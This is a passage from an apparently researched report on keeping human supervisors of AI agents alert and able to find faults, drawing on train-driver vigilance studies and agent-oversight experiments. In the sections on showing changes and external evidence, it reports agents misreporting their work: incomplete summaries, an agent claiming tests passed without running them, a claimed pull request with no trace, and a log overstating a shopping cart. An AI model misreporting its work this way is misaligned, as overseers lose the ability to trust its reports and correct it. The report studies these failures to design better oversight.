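The five drivers who also wore glasses accounted for 58 of the 64 events, possibly because the infrared lights on the glasses and the camera interfered with each other. The other four drivers give a fairer idea of how the camera would perform alone. They had 6 events in roughly 16 hours, or about three in an eight-hour night. If each one stopped the work, a supervisor would soon want the camera removed.

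The glasses moved with the driver but slipped out of place. They failed to detect either of one driver's pupils for almost five minutes. They recorded another driver's eyes as closed for 199 seconds, but the video showed that this was wrong. The researchers also lost the glasses' data for three of the ten legs because of technical problems, including a frozen laptop. Drivers found the glasses uncomfortable because they had to fit tightly.

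Dunn and colleagues concluded that neither device was ready for real cabs. Their study is good evidence of how often the devices lost data, but it did not compare them with an independent measure of alertness, so it can't show how many tired drivers the devices would catch even with perfect tracking.

### Tracking a supervisor's eyes or keyboard

A camera should work better at a desk than in a cab, because the supervisor sits closer to it and moves less. But the supervisor has more reasons to look away, such as reading documentation on a second screen or phoning the colleague who runs the database. A train at 80 miles an hour covers nearly 1,200 feet in 10 seconds, so a driver who looks away for that long could miss a signal. The agent in the overnight run averages less than one action in that time. A camera at a desk could therefore react only after the supervisor's eyes have been closed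 for a minute or more, so most brief tracking errors would not trigger it.

Used this way, a camera could detect sleep sooner than a button that appears every 10 minutes. It would not catch a supervisor who looked at the evidence but misread it, as some of the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment did.

Counting keystrokes is cheaper but less informative. A supervisor who spends five minutes carefully reading a proposed deletion may not touch the keyboard, while one who is writing emails in another window will seem busy. Dunn and colleagues describe a similar problem in cars, where steering movements can reveal drowsiness only if the driver is steering. As agents do more of the typing, keystrokes reveal less about the supervisor's attention. Occasional questions about the work are a better check on supervisors than either kind of tracking, and a camera is worth considering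 only where someone must stay awake all night.

Monitoring people's bodies also creates a problem of trust. Drivers preferred the camera to the glasses because they could ignore it, but Dunn and colleagues warn that drivers may fear punishment if it records them breaking a rule. As a more private alternative, Dunn and colleagues suggest radar, which can detect breathing and heartbeat through clothing without taking pictures. An employer could still misuse those readings, which are arguably more personal than a picture of someone at a desk.

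Rietveld (2024), in *Eyes on the Tracks*, discussed eye monitoring with four drivers and four office employees of Dutch Railways. Drivers worried that the company would use the data to blame individuals after an incident or to rate their performance. They also wanted to remain responsible for their own alertness, and did not always see an advantage over the deadman pedal they already had. Rietveld concluded that protecting the data, for example by not storing it, was crucial to winning acceptance. Eight people are too few to represent the whole workforce, but according to the thesis, Dutch drivers have gone on strike over new technology before.

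Storing nothing makes false alarms harder to identify. The American researchers could identify the 199-second false alarm only by watching the recording. A company could keep recordings during a short trial with volunteers, use them to measure false alarms, and then run the system without storage. In normal use, the camera would need to report only that the supervisor may be asleep, and the system could delete that message after the shift. Supervisors' answers to questions about the agent's work need similar limits. If managers use those answers to rank supervisors, people will focus on answering the questions instead of watching the agent.

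## Leaving the monitor part of the work

A designer can try to keep supervisors alert by leaving them some of the work instead of questioning them, on the theory that people stay engaged when they have a real job to do. The evidence supports this only in part. In simulators, drivers who kept part of the driving knew more about that part but sometimes less about everything else, so the choice of which part to leave them matters a great deal.

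It also matters whether the work is needed. Braking a train and writing the tests that an agent's code must pass are real work that won't get done unless the person does it, while a quiz is invented only to keep the person alert.

### Driving, half driving and watching

*Effects of Supervisory Train Control Technology on Operator Attention* (Marinakos, Sheridan and Multer, 2005) compared three ways of running a simulated high-speed train. Under manual control, the driver accelerated and braked with a lever. Under partial supervisory control, the driver set a speed and the system held it, like cruise control, but the driver still had to brake. Under full supervisory control, the system followed the signals and speed limits by itself while the driver watched. Twelve people, most of them students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made a 45-minute round trip in each mode.

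The researchers wanted failures to be rare, as they are in a real cab, so each trip had only about two. In one kind, a gauge showed that a motor had lost its current, and the driver had 12 seconds to notice and reset it. In the other, a wheel bearing's temperature rose unusually fast, and the driver had 20 seconds to respond. On nearly every trip, a car also broke down on a level crossing ahead. From time to time the experimenter froze the simulation, blanked the displays and asked the driver for the train's speed, its position and the state of the equipment. This tests what drivers know without relying on how well informed they think they are.

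*Effects of Control Automation on Operator Attention and Risk Probability* (Marinakos, 1997), a thesis on the same experiment, gives the share of equipment failures that drivers detected in each third of the trip.

| Mode | First 15 minutes | Second 15 minutes | Third 15 minutes | Whole trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full supervisory control | 89% | 78% | 78% | 81% |
| Manual control | 89% | 70% | 67% | 75% |
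| Partial supervisory control | 67% | 67% | 60% | 64% |

The thesis counts 83 failures and the later report 81, a difference that changes the overall rates by less than three percentage points. With fewer than 30 failures in each mode, the differences between modes could be due to chance. The decline over time was statistically significant. Drivers also raised 11 false alarms in the first half hour of their trips and none in the last 15 minutes, which suggests that by the end of a trip they wanted stronger evidence before reporting a failure.

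Partial control had the lowest detection rate of the three modes, even lower than full control, which suggests that keeping just any part of the job is not enough to keep people engaged. Drivers complained that the speed was hard to set because they had to use function keys for that and the lever to brake. They therefore kept checking the speedometer to see whether the train was doing what they had asked. When the simulation froze, they knew their speed better than drivers in either of the other modes, but their attention had narrowed to speed alone.

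Full control had the opposite effect. Drivers had time to look around the cab, and they gave the best answers about bearing temperature, motors and position. But they were least aware of their speed, which they needed to know to decide how hard to brake when a car blocked the crossing. On average, manual drivers stopped farther from the car than drivers in either supervised mode. One participant said of the supervised modes, "I had to jump from passively driving to actively driving."

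Losing track of speed can't be the whole explanation, because drivers under partial control knew their speed and still stopped closer to the car than manual drivers did. Having a hand on the lever seems to have helped too. The averages may understate the manual drivers' advantage, because they leave out two collisions, one in each supervised mode. But the differences are statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which assumes in advance that manual drivers will do better.

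The experiment is a poor guide to partial automation in general, because the awkward controls may have caused much of the narrowing. The failures were also unrelated to the automatic control, whereas an agent's supervisor mostly has to catch the agent's own mistakes, which may be harder. Marinakos and colleagues cite research on adaptive cruise control in which drivers collided with other vehicles more often when the system failed than when they drove manually.

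### Other experiments with automated trains

An earlier simulator experiment by Edward Lanzilotta, which Marinakos and colleagues summarise, had six failures per trip instead of two. Detection rates were also highest under full control and lowest under partial control. But when Lanzilotta asked drivers to rank the modes by how aware they felt of the situation, they put manual control first and full control last. Marinakos and colleagues had instead compared drivers' answers with the actual state of the train. People may feel better informed when they operate something themselves, even about things they have stopped checking. A designer shouldn't rely on supervisors' own reports of how closely they are following an agent.

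In the Australian experiment, students supervising an autopilot were slower to brake, which supports the finding that watching slows people down. For *Level of automation* (2009), Spring, McIntosh and colleagues trained 40 students to drive a simulated passenger train on an intercity route. According to the follow-up paper by Spring and colleagues, three groups drove by hand, with intermediate, low or no automation, and the autopilot group was slower than all of them. Some automation may therefore do little harm to reactions as long as the person still has to drive.

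American freight railways already leave the driver part of the work. Trip Optimizer, made by General Electric, controls the throttle to save fuel, and the driver takes over for braking and at low speeds. In *Modeling Human-Automation Function Allocation Effectiveness in Rail*, Brooks, Subrahmaniyan and colleagues (2017) tested it on 11 professional drivers in a simulator. Each drove 65 miles manually, with Trip Optimizer, and with an enhanced version that also sounded the horn and displayed upcoming signals. On each run, drivers had to report five faulty crossing gates.

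Drivers detected more of the faulty gates with automation. The researchers report an improvement of about 34 per cent but don't state which two conditions they compared. Most of the team worked for GE, which has an interest in the result, and the study had only 11 drivers. The finding is still plausible, because handling the throttle competes for attention with everything else. The drivers also kept plenty of real work, since the standard version was in control for 41 per cent of the run and the enhanced version for 66 per cent.

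Spending more time looking out of the window can't explain the improvement, at least for the one driver whose eye movements the researchers analysed. That driver looked outside 68 per cent of the time when driving manually and 64 or 65 per cent with automation.

Drivers working the controls also miss things. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Human Error Analyses Associated with Locomotive Cab Automation* (2022) describes ten simulator sessions in which three professional drivers used Trip Optimizer and PTC in various combinations. The researchers saw three errors. In the first, a busy driver overlooked a Trip Optimizer prompt for track information and then failed to notice that the system had switched itself to manual. In the other two, Trip Optimizer was in manual mode, and the driver failed to stop before a crossing in one and exceeded a speed limit by 40 per cent in the other.

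PTC was not in use during any of the three errors. It would have prevented the speeding, but not necessarily the missed stop, because the order to stop did not appear on the displays. Two of the errors happened while the person was driving, which suggests that people who are given real work still need an automatic check. The sessions were exploratory, so they don't show how often each error occurs.

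### Returning control for ten minutes

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, tested a more limited way to keep people involved. Participants in a flight simulation steered and managed fuel by hand while watching for failures in the automatic system that looked after the engines. The experiment lasted three 30-minute sessions.

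In the middle of the second session, one group took over the engine task for 10 minutes and then handed it back. In a second group, only the members who had been detecting too few failures did this. In the comparison groups, the engine task stayed automatic throughout. All the groups detected few failures in the first 40 minutes, but both groups that had taken over detected significantly more in the 40 minutes after manual control.

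This study gives an agent's designer better evidence than the train experiments do. It measured whether people noticed failures of the automation itself, it had comparison groups, and the manual work took only 11 per cent of the time. The participants were also busy with two other tasks, much like an engineer with several agent sessions open.

But the experiment can't show whether the benefit lasts longer than 40 minutes, or whether a tenth takeover in one night would help as much as the first. Participants also took over the same task they were monitoring, so ten minutes of unrelated work might not have helped at all. The result for the second group suggests that a company could ask only the supervisors who are missing faults to take over, but it would first need a way to identify them.

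### Inventing work to keep people alert

A job may not contain enough real work to share. In *A pilot study of low workload in train drivers* (2015), Robinson, Waters and colleagues at Britain's Transport Research Laboratory (TRL) gave drivers extra mental work instead. Nine drivers each made two simulated journeys of about two hours, at no more than 30 miles an hour and with no stops. On one journey, an experimenter asked 45 questions, one every mile, about the track, the instruments or what the driver would do in an emergency. Drivers could ignore any question that came at a bad moment.

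Drivers reported more effort and a higher workload on the journey with questions, and more of them described themselves as lively or energetic. Their average sleepiness reached 4.3 on a nine-point scale, compared with 5.5 on the journey without questions, though that difference could be due to chance.

Their driving did not improve on any measure. They kept to the speed limit no better, and reacted no faster to people working beside the track or to a level crossing with its barriers up. On both journeys they often failed to notice when a routine warning tone did not sound. Robinson and colleagues suggest that motivated drivers may have performed well enough without help, that an unfamiliar route may have kept them alert, and that the training simulator measured reactions too crudely. With only nine drivers, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

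The TRL questions resemble the hourly questions a supervisor might answer about an agent's work. The result suggests using such questions to check whether the supervisor is awake, without expecting them to make anyone better at finding faults. The drivers liked the questions in the simulator but did not want them in a real cab.

Robinson and colleagues also reviewed countermeasures for bored car drivers. In one simulator study, a trivia quiz reduced fatigue and improved driving, but only while the quiz lasted. In another, people who had to listen to a story and retell it stayed closer to the middle of the road, but also drove closer to the car in front. Drivers who listened to the radio drove better than those who didn't. They remembered less of the broadcast when traffic was heavy, so they seem to have ignored it when the road needed their attention. Any task invented for a supervisor should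 also be one they can ignore when monitoring needs their attention.

Extra work can still get in the way when something goes wrong. *Situation Awareness in Remote Train Operation* (Schackmann, Dreßler and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment with 160 people, including 28 train drivers. Participants acted as control-centre operators who take over a distant train at the system's request. In half of the experiment, they did a demanding visual search task while they waited. After each request, they had five seconds of video to find the reason for it.

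The search task reduced the odds of finding the reason by about a third, so someone who would otherwise have found 70 per cent of the reasons would have found about 61 per cent. But it also raised scores on general questions about the situation by about five percentage points. Schackmann and colleagues suggest that the task kept people engaged overall, but that they lost time when they had to switch. An agent's supervisor usually has far longer than five seconds, particularly if the agent waits, so the lost time should matter less.

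### Pointing and calling

Japanese railways add a small physical task to each real check. A driver approaching a signal looks at it, points at it and says aloud what it shows, for example "departure signal, proceed". Drivers do the same with the speedometer and the timetable, and platform staff do it with the doors and the platform edge. Pointing makes people turn towards the thing they are checking, and they have to decide what it shows before they can say it.

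Advocates usually cite figures from a 1994 experiment by Japan's Railway Technical Research Institute, in which people had to press the correct button. They pressed the wrong one 2.38 per cent of the time when they neither pointed nor called. The error rate was 1.00 per cent when they only called, 0.75 per cent when they only pointed, and 0.38 per cent when they did both, which is about 84 per cent lower than when they did neither.

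The experiment counted wrong button presses, so its result doesn't mean that pointing and calling prevents 84 per cent of railway accidents. Pressing the wrong button is a slip by someone already paying attention to a simple choice, and a supervisor who misunderstands an agent's work is making another kind of mistake. Pointing and speaking also take time, so part of the benefit may come from slowing down. And an experiment with frequent choices can't show what happens after years of practice. Drivers learned to work the Sifa pedal half asleep, and they could similarly learn to call out the signal they expect without reading the actual one.

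The nearest equivalent for an agent's supervisor is to state the effect of an irreversible action before approving it. Some software already makes users type the name of a database before deleting it, but people can copy the name without thinking. A better check would hide the number of customers an email will reach, ask the supervisor how many it should reach, and then compare the two. A supervisor who expects 40 and sees 4,000 has found a mistake. At 15 seconds each, checks on the 24 irreversible actions in the overnight run would take 6 minutes.

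### Choosing the supervisor's share

The supervisor can keep the first part of the job, setting the plan and writing the acceptance tests that the finished work must pass. Someone has to decide what the company will accept, and people already object to plans much more readily than to single commands. A supervisor who has worked out how to check that no customer loses an order during a database move will know what to look for in the morning. Most of this benefit is lost if the agent drafts the tests and the supervisor only approves them.

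Tests miss silent defects, as the checks did in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, and writing tests in the evening won't keep anyone alert at 3 a.m.

The supervisor can also do a share of the tasks without the agent's help. If the job is to move 40 customers' accounts to a new system, the supervisor could move the first two by hand, and the agent can then use them as examples. Doing some of the work may also slow the decline of the supervisor's skills over months.

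The train experiments suggest choosing the supervisor's share of the work carefully, because people learn most about the part they handle. A supervisor who only tidies the agent's documents will mostly learn to notice untidy documents. It is better for the supervisor to keep a task in which a mistake would be expensive, such as moving the account with the most complicated billing. The tools should also be easy to use, or the supervisor may spend the time struggling with them, as drivers did with the speed setting.

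A third option is for the supervisor to take over at scheduled points and continue the agent's task for 10 minutes before handing it back. This option follows Parasuraman and colleagues' experiment most closely. The supervisor also has to find out what the agent has been doing in order to continue the task.

Each takeover involves two changes of control, and both are awkward. *Measuring The Time Course of Engineer Workload During Automation Mode Transitions* (2019) found that drivers responded most slowly immediately after a change between manual and automatic control. Brooks and colleagues reported that drivers went outside the system's intended limits in 3 to 6 per cent of such changes, for example by leaving Trip Optimizer on after a signal at which they should have taken over. Many of these lapses happened while the driver was using the radio or near the start or end of a trip, and none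 led to a train passing a stop signal.

Nine takeovers a night would mean 18 changes of control. At the rates Brooks and colleagues found, a supervisor would make this kind of mistake once every one or two nights on average. The screen should therefore always show who is in control, and the agent should resume only when the supervisor explicitly hands the task back. An agent that restarts after a fixed 10 minutes could begin changing files while the supervisor is still editing them.

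### What a schedule costs

Suppose the overnight run takes the agent 8 hours and would take a person 40. The supervisor takes over for the last 10 minutes of every hour and does what the agent would have done in 2, so 52 minutes' worth of the agent's work gets done each hour. The run then takes 9 hours and 12 minutes, including 90 minutes of work by the supervisor. If the agent also has to wait 5 minutes before each of the nine takeovers while the supervisor catches up, the run takes almost 10 hours.

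A supervisor who sleeps through the night can also do part of the work. They could spend an hour in the evening on acceptance tests, another hour doing a sample of the work by hand, and 2 hours in the morning on the 24 irreversible actions. The table compares the arrangements, excluding catch-up time. It assumes the agent can do other work while the supervisor considers an irreversible action.

| Arrangement | Supervisor's hours | Hours saved compared with doing it all by hand |
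|---|---|---|
| Sleep, then decide the irreversible actions | 2 | 38 |
| The same, with tests and a sample of the work in the evening | 4 | 36 |
| Stay awake and watch all night | 8 | 32 |
| Stay awake and take over for 10 minutes every hour | 9.2 | 30.8 |

One objection is that companies use agents to avoid this work, so leaving some of it with people gives up much of the saving. The evening's work doubles the supervisor's hours from 2 to 4. The objection is stronger when one person supervises several agents. Someone who took over each of four agents for 10 minutes an hour would spend 40 minutes of every hour working by hand and have little time left to supervise.

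Most of the hours in the table come from keeping someone awake. The takeovers add 1.2 hours to the 8 already needed each night, or 15 per cent. If the supervisor would catch four in ten faults just by watching, they would have to catch 4.6 in ten with the takeovers to match the number caught per hour of their time. Parasuraman and colleagues' results make an improvement of that size plausible, but their participants weren't supervising AI agents or working through the night, so a company would have to measure it. If the company doesn't rely on anyone to catch faults during the night, it has no reason to keep the supervisor awake, with or without takeovers.

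For the overnight run, the evening's work is the better choice because it costs less than half as much as a night of watching and the supervisor does the demanding parts while rested. Scheduled takeovers make more sense where someone has to be on duty anyway, for example because the agent is changing a system that customers are using. If there are several agents, the supervisor could take over only the one whose mistakes would do the most damage.

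## Showing the monitor what is needed to find a fault

A supervisor who is awake, rested and doing part of the work can still approve a bad result if it looks the same on the screen as a good one. Presence checks and scheduled takeovers can't prevent this, so the designer also has to choose what the supervisor sees when judging the work. The most detailed evidence about what people miss comes from the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues.

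### What 36 programmers missed

Each participant did six short Python tasks, in two rounds of three. In each task, a coding agent wrote one function, such as one that adds up a member's charges. Every round contained one correct function, one with a silent defect and one that visibly failed the automatic checks, in an order that varied between participants. The code had to pass the checks before participants could hand it in. They could also read it, run it with their own inputs or question the agent. The instructions had warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

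Participants found and fixed 28 (39 per cent) of the 71 silent defects that had a usable result. They failed to fix the other 43 for several reasons.

| What the participant did | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
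| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Most people who missed a defect had made some effort to check. But in about four out of five failures, they never produced the evidence that would have exposed the defect. One participant ran some tests as well as the automatic checks and explained, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct".

Asking people how sure they are doesn't reveal the problem. In 79 per cent of the failures, participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a little more informative, but only when compared with their own usual rating. Of the sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed another, ten said they had been more thorough on the one they fixed. A manager would learn very little from comparing one supervisor's self-rating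 with another's.

Skill in Python mattered more. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of the difference is the time it takes to repair a defect after finding it, so these figures don't show that participants would have caught the defects they missed if they had spent another five minutes.

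Participants did better in the second round, fixing 51 per cent of the silent defects, up from 28 per cent in the first. They checked no more often, but their checks were more likely to reveal the defect, and they were better at recognising it. Between the rounds, the researchers had shown them which of their first three solutions were wrong. One participant said this "made me think there might be a trap". Supervisors who learn about their own misses may improve in the same way, but practice could also explain the gain.

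A visible failure may make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. If this effect is real, it is a problem for long runs, where a supervisor may see hours of good work between two faults.

But the 11 tasks came from only six people, and a result of 1 in 11 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 40 per cent. If the extra care had only worn off, the rate should have returned to about 39 per cent, the share of silent defects fixed by participants who had not yet met a visible failure in that round. The gap between 39 per cent and 1 in 11 remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but they call it suggestive rather than conclusive.

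The experiment also used short tasks and planted defects, and one participant admitted to trying less hard because the stakes felt low. Catch rates for individual tasks ranged from 8 to 75 per cent, so the overall rate of 39 per cent depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. The ways people missed defects are a better guide for a designer than the overall rate.

### The missing refund

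In one task, the function had to calculate how much each member owed. Approved charges add to the total, refunds reduce it, and cancelled charges don't count. The agent's code ignored refunds, as if they were cancelled charges. Invented amounts show which tests would expose the mistake.

| Test | Correct total | Total from the faulty code |
|---|---|---|
| A charge of $40 | $40 | $40 |
| A charge of $40 and a cancelled charge of $25 | $40 | $40 |
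| A charge of $40 and a refund of $40 | $0 | $40 |

The faulty code correctly handles the cancelled charge in the second test, though that is a sensible thing to try. Only the refund gives a wrong total. A participant could also have found the mistake by reading the refund code.

This was the easiest of the six silent defects, and 9 of 12 participants fixed it. Only 1 of 12 fixed the hardest, in a function that merged overlapping class times in the same room. The faulty code also merged back-to-back classes, so a class from 9 to 10 and another from 10 to 11 became one class from 9 to 11. Participants spent an average of 8.7 minutes on this task, compared with 6.1 on the billing task, and rated their confidence at 4.1 out of 5. Spending longer on a task helps little if the supervisor never tests a case that reveals the fault.

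The same is true when a supervisor checks an agent's work by sampling it. Suppose the agent in the overnight run has recalculated thousands of customers' balances using the faulty billing code, and 5 per cent of the customers have had a refund. If the supervisor checks 10 balances at random, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one belongs to a customer with a refund. They would have to check 45 to raise that chance to 90 per cent. If they could pick out a customer with a refund, they would need to check only one. The screen should therefore make unusual cases easy to find, for example by listing one customer for each kind of transaction.

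### Why counting activity misleads

Dissanayake and colleagues compared 21 measures of keyboard and mouse use. Participants paused more on the tasks where they fixed the defect, spending 62 per cent of their time not typing, compared with 43 per cent on the others. Typing speed, how often they deleted text and how far they moved the cursor did not distinguish the defects they fixed from those they missed.

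Multiplying these shares by the average times suggests that people typed for about 4 minutes when they succeeded and a little over 3 when they failed. They therefore spent most of the extra five minutes on something other than typing, probably reading the code, going back to the requirements or thinking about unusual cases, although some may have been waiting for the agent to make a repair.

Gaze was less useful. People who fixed a defect moved their eyes less often on average, but this mostly reflected differences between individuals. Among the 16 people who fixed one defect and missed another, the differences disappeared or reversed. Heart and breathing measurements from a watch did not distinguish success from failure either, and the heart sensor in the glasses was too noisy to use. These measurements were averaged over whole tasks, so a brief moment of alarm might not have shown up.

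This experiment produced usable gaze data for all 71 tasks, whereas the eye tracking of train drivers often lost track of the drivers' pupils. The experiment still couldn't show whether someone was evaluating the right thing.

A dashboard that scores supervisors by clicks, keystrokes or approvals per hour would therefore give little credit for the reading and thinking that seem to find defects, and supervisors would learn to click more. The dashboard shouldn't reward inactivity either. The participants were in a laboratory with the task in front of them, but a supervisor who stops typing at 3 a.m. may be asleep. It would be more useful to record whether the supervisor opened the evidence relevant to the decision, such as the account when deciding on a refund.

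### Showing what changed

Human reviewers can stop serious harm. In its *Incident Report*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a test it ran in 2026 in which a human reviewer stopped an AI agent's harmful contribution to a real software project. But an agent's supervisor often starts from a summary the agent wrote, which makes faults harder to find.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such summaries with the logs of 5,851 real coding sessions. On average, agents mentioned about one in eleven of their actions. A typical session had 59 actions and a summary with four claims. Summaries of work that developers later had to correct were only slightly less complete than usual, so a supervisor can't rely on a short summary as a warning sign. When an agent had departed from its plan, its summary tended to resemble the plan more than what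 the agent had done.

If the summary of the overnight run mentioned one in eleven of the agent's 2,400 actions, and was no more likely to mention irreversible actions than others, it would include about 2 of the 24 irreversible ones. The overall share would probably be smaller than one in eleven, because a summary doesn't grow in proportion to the run.

Showing the monitor everything doesn't work well. Several of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues interviewed skipped the agent's displayed reasoning because there was too much of it. A log can also record the wrong result. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), twelve employees of a technology company supervised an agent that used a web browser. In one session, the agent's log recorded three items added to a shopping cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart contained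 only two.

A reviewer can see that mistake at once if the screen shows the cart itself. For most work, the equivalent is a comparison of the state before and after the run, including things that should have stayed the same. In *Task-State Governance*, Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026) built a system that shows, for each item, what the user wants, what must not change, and what the application currently displays. If the task is to postpone a meeting by a day, the calendar and the announcement should change but the flight booking should not. The flight may not appear in a log of the agent's steps, whether or not the agent has changed it.

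In a study with 37 participants, people rated their trust in the agent at 5.5 on a seven-point scale with this display, compared with 4.4 with a chat window. They also felt more able to correct the agent (5.6 compared with 4.6). But their interventions succeeded no more often, and by the end of the task 18 of 35 had succeeded with each display. They answered 85 per cent of questions about the state of the task correctly with this display and 73 per cent with the chat window, but only eight people answered such questions with both, too few to confirm the difference.

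The reason to show changes of state is that they put the evidence of certain faults on the screen. Whether supervisors then find more faults depends on the display, so the designer should judge it by how many faults they catch rather than by how much they like it. A supervisor who feels more in control without catching more faults may be worse off than before.

### Getting evidence from outside the agent

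Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also tested a better organised display. It listed the requirements of a task and the agent's assumptions, and linked each to a screenshot or a passage in the log. Twelve people judged whether the agent's answers were correct, sometimes with this display and sometimes with an ordinary log. They were right 77 per cent of the time with the new display and 73 per cent with the ordinary log, a difference that doesn't mean much in such a small study. They found errors faster with the new display, in 230 seconds instead of 271.

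But when they wrongly accepted an answer, they were more confident with the new display (4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6). The likely reason is the list of requirements with green ticks. The researchers based the ticks on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still got a tick. Better layout can save time, as it also did in an eight-person test in *AgentGUI* (2026), but it can make a false claim more convincing.

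The evidence should come from something the agent doesn't control. A separate program can count the records in a database, and a payment provider can list the refunds it made. The supervisor can keep the acceptance tests where the agent can run but not edit them. The following table gives examples for a run that moves customer accounts to a new system.

| The agent's claim | Evidence to show beside it |
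|---|---|
| All tests pass | The test program's own output, with the time it ran and the time of the last change to the code |
| All accounts moved | The number of accounts and their total balance in each system, counted by a separate program |
| Refunds handled correctly | One account with a refund, before and after the move |
| Customers notified | The number of messages and the recipients, from the mail server |

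The first row is meant to catch a mistake that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found in real sessions. In one, an agent reported that all tests passed, but it had only searched the test files and never run them. In another, an agent reported creating a pull request, but the log contained no command that would do so. They suggest marking every claimed result that no action in the log checked. Software can do this reliably if it looks for specific events, such as a run of the test program after the last edit.

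A second language model is a weaker source of independent evidence. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used one to decide whether the log supported an agent's claims, and then checked 99 of its decisions by hand. The model accepted 66 claims, but the human reader accepted only 36. The sample contained only claims that simple rules could not settle, so the error rate would be lower for a typical summary. The model's leniency is still worrying, because a lenient checker gives a supervisor false reassurance.

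Yang and colleagues used a separate verifier that looks at new screenshots and can't read the agent's reasoning, so the agent's explanations can't influence it. In their tests, however, both ran on the same model, so they could misread a screen in the same way. The complete system met every requirement in 21 of 36 test tasks, compared with 18 for an agent working alone, and took about 2.2 times as long. At that rate, an 8-hour overnight run would take almost 18 hours. A designer could reduce the extra time by checking only the irreversible actions and the final state.

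### Stating what nobody tested

When code passes its tests, a supervisor has a reason to stop looking for faults. Developers who oversee coding agents often assume that such code is correct, according to research that Mitchell and colleagues cite. In the programming experiment, a general warning that the checks were incomplete did not prevent this.

A specific warning, such as "No test included a refund", might work better because the supervisor would know what to try next. Testing a refund would expose the billing mistake. One participant who caught a defect in another task had noticed a similar gap in the supplied example, which never mixed capital and small letters. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that future systems should highlight untested requirements, but nobody in their experiment had such help, so its benefit is a reasonable guess.

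Standard software that reports which lines of code the tests have run can't replace this list. If refunds and cancelled charges go through the same faulty line, a test with a cancelled charge will run that line, and the software will count it as tested even if no test includes a refund. It is safer to start from the requirements and record which test covers each one. A supervisor who writes the acceptance tests in the evening can make this record at the same time.

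The display should also separate what the agent confirmed from what it couldn't find. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked people to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. In six of the twelve completed attempts, the agent estimated the youth price because it could not find it, and only three of the six people noticed. A label such as "youth price not found; estimated" would have told them where to look. In a later test, participants praised a list of assumptions for the same reason, and one valued seeing what the agent "seemed to be unable to find".

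### Marking what can't be undone

The supervisor's list of changes should put irreversible steps first, because mistakes in them are the most urgent to catch. Yang and colleagues label actions as reversible, irreversible, or impossible to take back but possible to make up for. For example, a second message can correct an announcement that gave the wrong date. Before undoing anything, the system shows the user which steps it can and can't restore.

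Knowing that a remedy exists helps the supervisor decide how quickly to act. If the agent emailed the wrong price to 40 customers at 2 a.m., a correction sent before they open their inboxes may prevent most of the harm, but by noon some will have placed orders. For such actions, the display should show the remedy and how long it will remain useful.

Labels based on typed commands will miss some of these actions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich searched the coding sessions for dangerous commands, such as those that delete whole folders or overwrite shared history, and found that these made up 0.3 per cent of all actions, which would be about 8 in a run of 2,400. The invented overnight run has 24 because it also includes emails and other steps with effects outside the code, which such a search would not find.

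### Asking for a prediction first

Mitchell and colleagues note that people agree more readily with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. A designer can therefore ask the supervisor for an answer before showing the system's. This is a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes someone think before they can continue. In an experiment with 199 people published in 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that such steps reduced people's reliance on wrong advice from an AI system more than explanations did. But people tended to dislike the steps that worked best.

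More recent evidence is mixed. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with a plan and a draft produced by an AI system. Three of the plans contained planted errors. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, and another had to say what would happen if the most important step failed. A third group did both, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed".

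People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans, significantly fewer than those who imagined a failure, but they did not do significantly better than people who had no exercise. When the researchers adjusted for the task and for differences between participants, looking for assumptions was associated with less than half the odds of a correct judgement, compared with no exercise. Because the two analyses gave opposite results, the experiment can't show that the exercise helps. Doing both exercises was no better than doing one.

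The exercises did not noticeably increase overall mental workload. Participants thought the question about a failed step was more helpful, but it did less to stop them accepting faulty plans. A company that asked its staff which exercise to use would probably have picked the less effective one.

Participants had also seen the finished draft before they did the exercise, so it did not test whether they could predict a result. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that experienced reviewers may learn to type meaningless text into a box for their reasoning, and that adding such a step without relaxing an impossible deadline may leave less time for the cases that matter most. Software can, however, compare a prediction, such as the number of people who will receive an email, with the outcome. A supervisor can still guess carelessly, but if the guess is wrong, somebody has to explain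 the mismatch.

The best time to ask the supervisor for predictions about the overnight run is the evening before, when nobody is waiting for an answer. The supervisor could choose five accounts, including one with a refund and one with a cancelled charge, and work out by hand what each balance should be after the move. At 2 minutes each, this takes 10 minutes. In the morning, the software shows the predictions beside the balances in the new system. If the refunded account should be at $0 but the new system shows $40, the supervisor can tell that something is wrong without reading any code.

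But predictions cover only the cases the supervisor thought of, so a supervisor who forgets about refunds when choosing the accounts will miss the same defect as before. A colleague who knows the billing system could choose one or two of the accounts, or the software could suggest an account for each requirement that no test covers.

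## Testing monitors with planted faults

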